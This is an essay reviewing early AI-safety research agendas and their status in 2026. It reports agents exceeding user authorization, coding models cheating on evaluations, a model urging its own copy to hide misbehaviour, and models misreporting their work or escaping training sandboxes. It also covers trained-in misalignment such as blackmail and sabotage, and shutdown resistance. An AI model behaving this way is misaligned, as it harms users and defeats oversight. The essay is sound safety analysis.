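*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is alignment's best-known early list of problems. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, and Chris Olah wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They wanted to turn attention from speculation about superintelligent machines to problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once.

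"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. Most of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a numerical reward. The paper sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design. If the designer chose the wrong reward, the result may be side effects or reward hacking. If the right reward is impractical to work out often, the problem is scalable supervision, which the paper also calls scalable oversight. Even with the right reward, an agent may do damage while it is still learning (safe exploration) or meet situations unlike those it trained on (distributional shift).

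An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates all five problems, and the paper proposes experiments for each.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Experiment proposed in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Put an agent in a world where it can distort its own perceptions |
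| Scalable supervision | Throw away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers | Show an agent its reward on only 10% of its attempts at a simple task |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | Build a set of toy worlds with varied but predictable dangers |
| Distributional shift | Use factory cleaning chemicals in an office | Build a speech recognizer that knows when it is uncertain |

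### Side effects

An agent rewarded only for moving a box has no reason to spare a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything that an agent might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalizing change in general. One version of the idea is:

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(state after acting, state if the agent had done nothing)

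Here d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets how much the difference counts. Penalizing any departure from the starting state would be simpler, but the agent would then resist changes that people make. Doing nothing can be a harmful baseline, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can be described as constant or as always changing.

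Researchers soon ran experiments of this kind. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a task in DeepMind's 2017 AI Safety Gridworlds in which the agent must reach a place without irreversibly changing its surroundings. Two standard agents of the time could not satisfactorily solve the whole set of gridworlds. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalizing an agent for making states unreachable that would have been reachable if it had done nothing. Another method, inverse reward design, treats the stated reward as incomplete, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* credits it with avoiding side effects to some degree.

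Language models changed the problem because their training text contains a great deal about what people value, so designers no longer have to list every object, such as a vase, that an agent shouldn't break. The main concern now is whether an agent with access to someone's files and accounts keeps to what that person authorized. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) is close in design to the vase experiment. Each of its 648 tasks can be completed by a laborious authorized method but also offers a tempting unauthorized shortcut, so an agent that takes the shortcut has overstepped unnecessarily.

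The clearest overall figure comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), in which agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 attempts at assigned tasks. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, settings and software. Some agents overstepped and still failed to finish the task. Agents overstepped about as often when doing so directly harmed safety or privacy as when it did not, so the prospect of harm apparently did little to restrain them.

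*OverAct* (2026) distinguishes what the user's words require, what the user would want, and what a company's rules permit. It measures excess by the first standard, and does not claim that every excess is unwelcome or harmful. A user who asks a banking agent to check a balance may be glad if it also mentions an unusual payment, so the result does not mean that a fifth of tasks went badly wrong.

Developers can also enforce limits from outside the agent, with software that blocks unauthorized actions. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tested this on several agents competing for shared resources. The software blocked the violations and, when the agents could complete the task legitimately, prevented most of the harm. But an agent could still misreport the state of its task to disadvantage another agent.

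In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, says the model pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The penalty proposed in 2016 involves the same trade-off, because an agent with a high enough λ would do nothing. OpenAI had a test for the problem and acted on the result, but the new model was still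 worse than its predecessor at staying within scope, even though it was better at finishing tasks.

### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it finds an easy way to satisfy the reward as written but not as the designer meant it. Amodei and colleagues gave several causes. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when people use it as a target. For example, a robot that cleans well usually uses a lot of bleach, but one rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. Another cause is that a capable agent might tamper with whatever computes its reward, such as a sensor or a piece of software.

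Later in 2016 OpenAI showed an agent playing a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets over and over, and never finished the race. Today the most studied examples of reward hacking come from agents that write software, because automated tests usually determine their reward.

The June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, shows how much cheating can affect a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counted as cheating any exploitation of bugs in the test environment and any use of strategies that the task disallowed. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended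 on how it scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

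METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because they could have learned to hide it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted the same limit in one of its own proposals, trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that alert an agent's designers if the agent exploits them. A capable enough agent might recognize the trip wire and do something less obvious instead. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds a modern version, with opportunities to cheat that let software determine for certain whether an agent used them. But a falling cheating rate would not be enough to mark the problem as resolved, because a model may have learned to avoid detection.

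Other studies suggest that cheating is common on difficult work. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examined tasks that coding models solve only some of the time and found that leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Some did so while recognizing that they were being tested. Because the tasks were so difficult for the models, the result is weak evidence about routine work.

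*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to a whole operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This may mean that more capable models game the tests less. But some of the gap may be ordinary incompetence, since a weak programmer who isn't trying to game the tests can still write features that work separately and fail together.

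Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves in other situations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack during training on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the spread of misbehaviour with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, trained on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it was cheating almost every time by the end. It also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as by blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system or framing a colleague.

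The same experiment supports inoculation prompting, a partial remedy for the damage from reward hacking. A model trained with instructions that permitted hacking in this case still learned to hack, but its misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never hacked. Another team's replication found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

### Scalable supervision

Ideally, the cleaning robot's reward would depend on how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can make such an inspection after every training attempt, so designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues asked how an agent could learn from a few careful judgements and many quick checks. They suggested that it could learn to predict the careful judgement, or ask for it only when it would be most useful.

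This narrower question has a good answer. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second model learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did in these experiments, far below the 10% in the 2016 proposal.

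The same method produced much of the improvement in how well language models follow instructions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Supervisors had seen only a small sample of the model's answers, but they had also improved its behaviour on questions they had not checked.

The method works as long as people can tell which answer is better. In the 2017 work, one simulated robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The same problem arises on a larger scale with code. Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents now produce more code than any developer can review, so in practice developers rely on tests to supervise them. Their hidden tests show that passing the visible ones doesn't reliably indicate that a program works.

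People also often rely on an agent's own account of its work, which is another signal that takes little effort to obtain. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its actions was therefore a supervision problem as well as a product fault. METR also reports that in some of OpenAI's incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings do not give a single rate of supervision failure. Measuring one would require reliable knowledge of what the agents did, which supervisors usually lack.

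### Safe exploration

An agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn, and some of them may be disastrous. Random exploration is acceptable in a video game but not in a helicopter. Safe exploration was arguably the most studied of the five problems in 2016. Researchers had proposed learning from human demonstrations, exploring in simulation first, and letting an agent act freely only where it could recover from its worst mistake. To illustrate the value of prior knowledge, Amodei and colleagues noted that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger.

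In 2019, OpenAI built the sort of test that the paper had proposed. Safety Gym is a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to reach its goal while avoiding hazards. Language models have since reduced the need for blind exploration, because they learn from human text before they take any actions. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning in isolated computer environments, where mistakes should have no outside effects.

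In 2026 that isolation failed several times, and agents in training and testing reached real systems belonging to outside organizations. OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during testing. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards. According to Mint, an agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

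Letting an agent explore freely inside a boundary is safe only if it cannot leave. The designers of a robot's test area can usually work out where the robot might go, but an agent that is good at finding weaknesses in software may find one in its enclosure that the designers missed. The news reports describe incidents but omit how many training runs passed without one, so readers cannot calculate a rate from them. Still, agents repeatedly reached systems they had no authority to use, which bounded exploration is meant to prevent.

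Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release, so its public products may be safer than the incidents suggest. But safe exploration is mainly about what happens during learning, so an unsafe training run is still a problem even if the resulting product is safe.

### Distributional shift

Suppose an engineer trains a speech recognizer on a set of recordings, 90% of them clear and 10% noisy. It gets 95% of the words right in clear speech and 60% in noisy speech, so its average accuracy on recordings with the same mix is 91.5%. If half of its users' speech is noisy, accuracy falls to 77.5%, although the system has not changed.

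One method in the 2016 paper corrects for such a change by giving each training example x a weight:

Weight = p\*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

Here p₀(x) is how often that kind of example occurs in training and p\*(x) is how often it occurs in use. Clear recordings get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and noisy ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, and it fails for inputs that never occurred in training, because p₀(x) is then zero. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system that would often perform well on unfamiliar inputs and would detect when it was performing badly.

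Training on much more varied data has brought much progress on the first aim. OpenAI trained its speech recognizer Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings. On various unfamiliar test sets, it made about 55% fewer errors than a conventionally trained system that did equally well on a standard test set. There has been less progress on the second aim. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts in their sample contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said.

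For agents, the change that matters may be in the software around the model. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its authorization in 13.5% of attempts with OpenAI's own agent software and in 18.9% with Anthropic's. Safety testing the model with one company's software is therefore not enough to predict how often it will overstep with another's.

A change from testing to real use may be harder to guard against, because some models can tell the two apart. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can leave a model with misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, so a test without the right trigger would miss it. Jose and Stastny found a related gap between what a model said and how it behaved. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented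 reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to prevent the wider misalignment that had followed when the model learned to hack. Afterwards the model expressed this belief in conversation, even when challenged, but once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The best evidence that researchers can reduce such failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, AI agents worked on ten failures, including reward hacking, deception, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one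 chip, and shared their results. The agents could not use the test data or copy behaviour from a stronger model.

Progress on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so they could not do well by improving on only one. For example, a method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 4% on another would have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of only 16%.

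The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, for nearly all the failures, to open-ended audits, in which another AI model tries to provoke the misbehaviour through conversation. Optimizing for a single test did not produce gains that generalized, which fits the 2016 suggestion that training on several distributions would help with unfamiliar ones.

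Twenty-eight experienced human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

However, a significant reduction can leave much of a failure in place. In two runs on sycophancy with the full set-up, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The target models in the main experiments were also small. A separate trial used about 2,400 training examples to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% in an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The trial's result is impressive for so few examples, but neither version was close to a perfect score.

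The automated researchers sometimes hacked their own reward. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%). In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as the best involved cheating, but the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitoring caught.

This approach works only if someone has already defined a failure well enough to measure it. Chen and colleagues therefore set scalable oversight apart as a task that is hard to supervise. They also did not test whether the gains survive prolonged reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Jose and Stastny's model became misaligned. The study shows that researchers can often reduce a known failure quickly and with few resources, but it gives much less reason to expect this for failures that nobody has yet learned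 to measure.

### Coding the list strictly and practically

Under a strict coding, a problem counts as resolved only if specialists accept a general solution. None of the five meets this standard, so the resolution rate is 0%. Under a practical coding, a problem counts as resolved if deployed systems have it much less than one would expect from the methods of 2016. Two of the five meet this standard, so the rate is 40%.

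| Problem | Closed? | Much reduced in practice? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | No | No | Agents exceed their authorization in about a fifth of tasks |
| Reward hacking | No | No | Leading coding models often cheat on hard tasks |
| Scalable supervision | No | Yes | Learning from a few human judgements works when people can judge the result |
| Safe exploration | No | No | Agents reached real systems during training and testing |
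| Distributional shift | No | Yes | Broad training data has made systems much better with unfamiliar inputs |

Both positive judgements are debatable. The practical rate also falls to 0% if supervision has to work for tasks that people cannot judge and a system has to know when a situation is beyond its competence. A more lenient reader could raise the rate to 60% by counting side effects as a yes, since agents stayed within their authorization in about four fifths of tasks. Outside enforcement would support that reading where developers use it.

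For safe exploration, the answer is no because the coding includes training. Someone who looked only at finished products might say yes.

The strict result is weak evidence about the field, since five hard questions can easily go ten years without an answer. The five are also not independent. An agent that breaks into another company's system during a test may be hacking its reward, causing a side effect and exploring unsafely at once. The wording also makes it almost impossible for a problem to count as strictly solved, because most of the entries are questions about how to "ensure" good behaviour, with no criterion for when the work is finished.

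Researchers have made more progress on the proposed experiments. They have built the toy environments, trained agents from sparse human judgements and planted loopholes to detect reward hacking. The clearest shortfall is the speech recognizer that estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

The systems have also changed since 2016. Amodei and colleagues expected the problems to become more important as agents became more capable and autonomous and worked in more complex environments. In 2016, an agent could not overstep its authority over someone's email because it had no access to it. The methods may therefore have improved while the number of ways to fail grew faster. There is no measurement from 2016 that would separate these two effects.

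All five questions are persistent by the definitions used for the other lists. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used them, along with the cleaning robot example, to introduce AI safety eight years later.

### Was the list too narrow?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that the list attributes accidents too narrowly to the technology. They compare three of the five problems with real cases, leaving out reward hacking and distributional shift.

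For safe exploration they discuss two fatal car crashes in which a human was supposed to intervene but did not. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver did not take over, and investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes.

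Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' private records. The harm came from people's decisions about what data to use, not from an agent's actions. Raji and Dobbe stress that those who control a system may knowingly put their own interests ahead of other people's. They also include the hidden effects of building AI systems, such as poorly paid data labelling and energy use.

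The example given for oversight is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Doctors revised lung cancer treatment after a new drug succeeded in a trial with only four lung cancer patients, but so few cases did not change Watson's recommendations.

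These cases do not show that the 2016 problems were badly chosen. Neither car was trying out an action to learn from it, and both recognition failures look more like distributional shift. Raji and Dobbe also selected a handful of cases, which cannot show how often organizational failures cause accidents. Amodei and colleagues deliberately limited their list to accidents and named privacy, fairness and misuse as related problems outside it. But the crashes do show that a technical safeguard can fail because nobody uses it properly, and the list has no entry for that.

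*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) has since made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report. The events of 2026 give it some support. Mint reports that OpenAI responded to its incidents partly by introducing a new monitoring system and requiring engineers to use stronger security guardrails in tests. These are changes in how the company works, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved.

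## What became of alignment's theoretical problems?

Some alignment researchers wanted definitions and theorems before experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published the longest list of theoretical alignment problems in December 2014, eighteen months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Researchers have since resolved about two of the fifteen. That is a normal rate for hard mathematics, but MIRI judged progress too slow and turned to other work.

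*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) listed 14 technical problems and one philosophical problem about systems smarter than people. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), six supporting papers went into more detail, and the list got its present title for a 2017 Springer anthology.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess position, unlike a step in a calculation, does not determine the next step. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: searching the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search a tree that large, but Shannon's description gives programmers an ideal to approximate with shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligent agents before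 anyone built a dangerous one. They expected progress soon but were less sure that anyone could fully solve the problems.

| Problem | Question, in brief | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | How should an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Open |
| Ontology identification | How can an agent find the things its goal mentions in a model of the world built from other concepts? | Open |
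| Theory of counterfactuals | How should an agent work out what each possible action would lead to? | Open |
| Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed program had chosen differently, what would other programs have done? | Open |
| Impossible possibilities | How can a limited reasoner approximate consistent probabilities for logical claims? | Resolved in principle |
| Logical priors | Which starting probabilities for such claims are satisfactory? | Resolved in principle |
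| Vingean reflection | How can an agent judge a smarter agent without predicting its every action? | Partly resolved |
| Löbian obstacle | How can an agent trust a system that reasons as it does, without paradox? | Partly resolved |
| Corrigibility | What reasoning reflects the fact that an agent may be dangerously flawed? | Open |
| Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand without wanting to cause or prevent the switch? | Partly resolved |
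| Domesticity | How can designers safely give an agent a reason to have little impact? | Open |
| Multi-level world-models | How can an agent build models at several levels of detail from sense data? | Open |
| Ambiguity identification | How can an agent notice what its training data leave undecided? | Open |
| Operator modeling | How can an agent model a person accurately and extract that person's preferences? | Open |
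| Normative uncertainty | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? | Open |

Researchers have made some progress on several of the open problems. Training on human comparisons, for instance, is a practical step towards operator modeling. Vanessa Kosoy published a formal theory of naturalized induction in 2021, but specialists have not generally accepted it as the answer.

Two of the 15 problems, or 13%, have been resolved. Over twelve years, this implies a constant rate of about 1.2% a year, close to the estimates for famous mathematical conjectures. One 2016 paper resolved both problems. The ten years since then without another resolution are not surprising, because at 1% a year the chance that the other 13 would all stay unresolved is 27%. A stricter reader would put the resolution rate at zero, because no real machine could use the paper's method.

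### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studied logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle. A person can find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 by calculating, but has to look at a coin to learn how it landed. An agent is logically uncertain whenever it has a complete description of a program but has not had time to work out what the program will do.

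Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it assumes, in effect, that the reasoner has already finished every calculation. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, a claim is at least as likely as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Researchers had been listing the features of a good solution since at least 1950. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and others defined starting probabilities with several of these features, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no algorithm could approximate them.

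Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. Each day a theorem prover publishes more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the day's prices. The definition of a badly priced market is exact:

A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings have a lower limit but no upper limit across all days and all worlds that the theorems have not yet ruled out.

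Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Each later share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever prove. Ten shares in one claim at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents cost $5. Once the prover establishes that at least one of the two claims is true, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10, even if the axioms can never determine which claim is true.

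A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues informally that such a market's prices are good. If they failed to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, about one in ten distant digits should be a 7. If the market kept charging 5 cents for shares that pay $1 when a particular distant digit is a 7, a trader who bought them would make about 5 cents a share on average.

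Self-reference could keep the market from settling on a price, as with the claim "the price of this claim is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the claim is false and they should sell. No price would be stable if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

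"Logical Induction" proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any set of axioms that a computer can list. The algorithm gives possible traders limited budgets, combines their orders, and sets each day's prices so that the combined orders can gain almost nothing. In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, as the question about impossible possibilities required. The limiting price of every claim that the axioms cannot disprove is above zero, which makes the limit a reasonable answer to the question about logical priors.

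The reasoner also learns to trust its own future probabilities, which avoids a classic paradox and partly overcomes the Löbian obstacle. But trusting its own future beliefs is easier than trusting a smarter successor with a different design.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can compute in general how long its prices take to become accurate. They left four questions open:

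- How can a reasoner direct its effort to one claim, such as Goldbach's conjecture?
- How should it answer questions about impossible cases? In 1993 a mathematician could say sensibly what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Now that it is proved, anything at all follows from its being false.
- How can old evidence support a new theory? Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet it counted in his favour.
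- Could a small, fast version work well in a limited field?

Only the last is clearly a successor question, because it arose from the market method. The second is closely related to the 2014 problem of logical counterfactuals, and philosophers had discussed the problem of old evidence for decades.

### Corrigibility and the off switch

A corrigible system accepts correction or shutdown. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist both, because it will achieve less if someone switches it off. Punishing it for deceiving its operators does not remove that reason, and a clever agent might mislead them in a way that the definition of deception doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents with no incentive to deceive.

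They described a smaller version called the shutdown problem. The task is to write preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press. Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference does this with a compensating payment:

Utility = task value if nobody presses the button; shutdown value + θ if someone does

θ = expected task value without a press − expected shutdown value with one

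If the agent expects 100 from its task and 10 from shutting down, θ is 90, which raises the value of shutting down to 100 as well. The agent then gains nothing by hiding the shutdown button or pressing it, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken button or making sure that any other agents it builds will obey one. Soares and Fallenstein called the technique a partial solution.

A 2024 proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why the problem is hard. Agents that meet a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. One condition is that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is indifferent. Thornley proposed dropping this condition for pairs of outcomes in which the agent shuts down at different times.

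Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between early and late shutdown will choose late shutdown if it comes with a tiny bonus, while an agent that lacks a preference may still lack one after the bonus, and so have no reason to give anything up to control the button. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward that fell when an agent kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary the time while still pursuing their goals effectively. This is progress on the shutdown problem, but an agent that behaves this way could still mislead its operators about something else.

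### Why MIRI moved away from this research

MIRI reduced its commitment in stages. Its *New paper* (2016), written shortly before the institute released logical induction, reported "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty" and announced that about half of MIRI's time would go to a new agenda of eight research areas in machine learning. MIRI described working on several approaches at once as partly a hedge, in case some problems proved unsolvable in practice. From 2017 its main effort was a third, more engineering-heavy programme, which its leaders considered largely a failure by the end of 2020.

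MIRI (2024) says it began to retreat from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. It concluded that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists public communication and policy change as the top priority. The institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development.

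According to *MIRI updates*, the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, was to leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had not yet secured funding, but was returning to the research he considered most important. So by the definitions used for the other lists, the field has not dropped these problems, although their main sponsor has stopped funding the team that worked on them.

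### Eliciting latent knowledge

Ontology identification soon reappeared in a form suited to trained AI systems. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how to judge how much diamond a world contains when the model of that world is not written in terms of atoms. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, also used a diamond as the example in its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

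In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. A thief could take the diamond and fix a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but the system's internal model might represent the theft, because it would need that information to predict the video. ARC asked how to train the system to report honestly whether the diamond is still there.

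The obvious method is to reward correct answers, but trainers can do this only when they know the answer. A system trained this way could learn to translate its internal model into plain language, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. The two strategies give the same answers in every case the trainers understand. They differ when a theft fools the trainers, and the training data contain no correct answers for such cases.

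The Alignment Research Center limited the problem to "straightforward" questions, whose answer is unambiguous and known to the model. It offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies and tested each one by looking for a case in which it would fail. In one early batch, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of them. It had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest in February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

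The prizes averaged about $7,800, near the bottom of the range on offer, and none came near the top. ARC was paying for useful ideas, and nobody had solved the problem. Its standard was strict, since one plausible counterexample could rule out a method that might work in most real systems. Experimenters have therefore tried less ambitious versions. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched language models for an internal signal of truth that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Their method often recovered correct answers without labelled examples, but it cannot guarantee that the signal represents the model's information about what is true rather than what people would believe.

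ARC's later research was more theoretical. In a 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving anything about it. Such an argument treats facts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect infinitely many twin primes because primes seem to be scattered almost at random. ARC hoped to use similar arguments to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. In the vault example, an explanation of normal videos would involve a diamond reflecting light into the camera. If a new video looked the same for a different reason, a monitor could raise an alarm without translating the system's whole model. With this approach, solving ELK depended on defining a good heuristic argument, another unsolved problem and one close to logical uncertainty.

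### Debate and obfuscated arguments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. A person who could not answer the question alone might still be able to follow a dispute about one small step. In a recursive debate, the first debater divides a claim into smaller claims and the second picks one to challenge. The first then divides that claim, and they repeat this until the judge can check what remains. A dishonest debater should lose, because the opponent can trace the error to a step that is plainly false.

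Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that debate can fail. In experiments where people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a flaw that neither side could find. Barnes illustrated the problem with testing whether a large number is prime, an example that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses.

Suppose the number is the product of two different large primes, and the first debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The second debater can quickly show that the number is not prime with a fast algorithm like the one from 2002, but finding the false claim means finding the factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A random challenge would succeed one time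 in a thousand. The judge cannot solve this by ruling against every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because many sound arguments would lose too.

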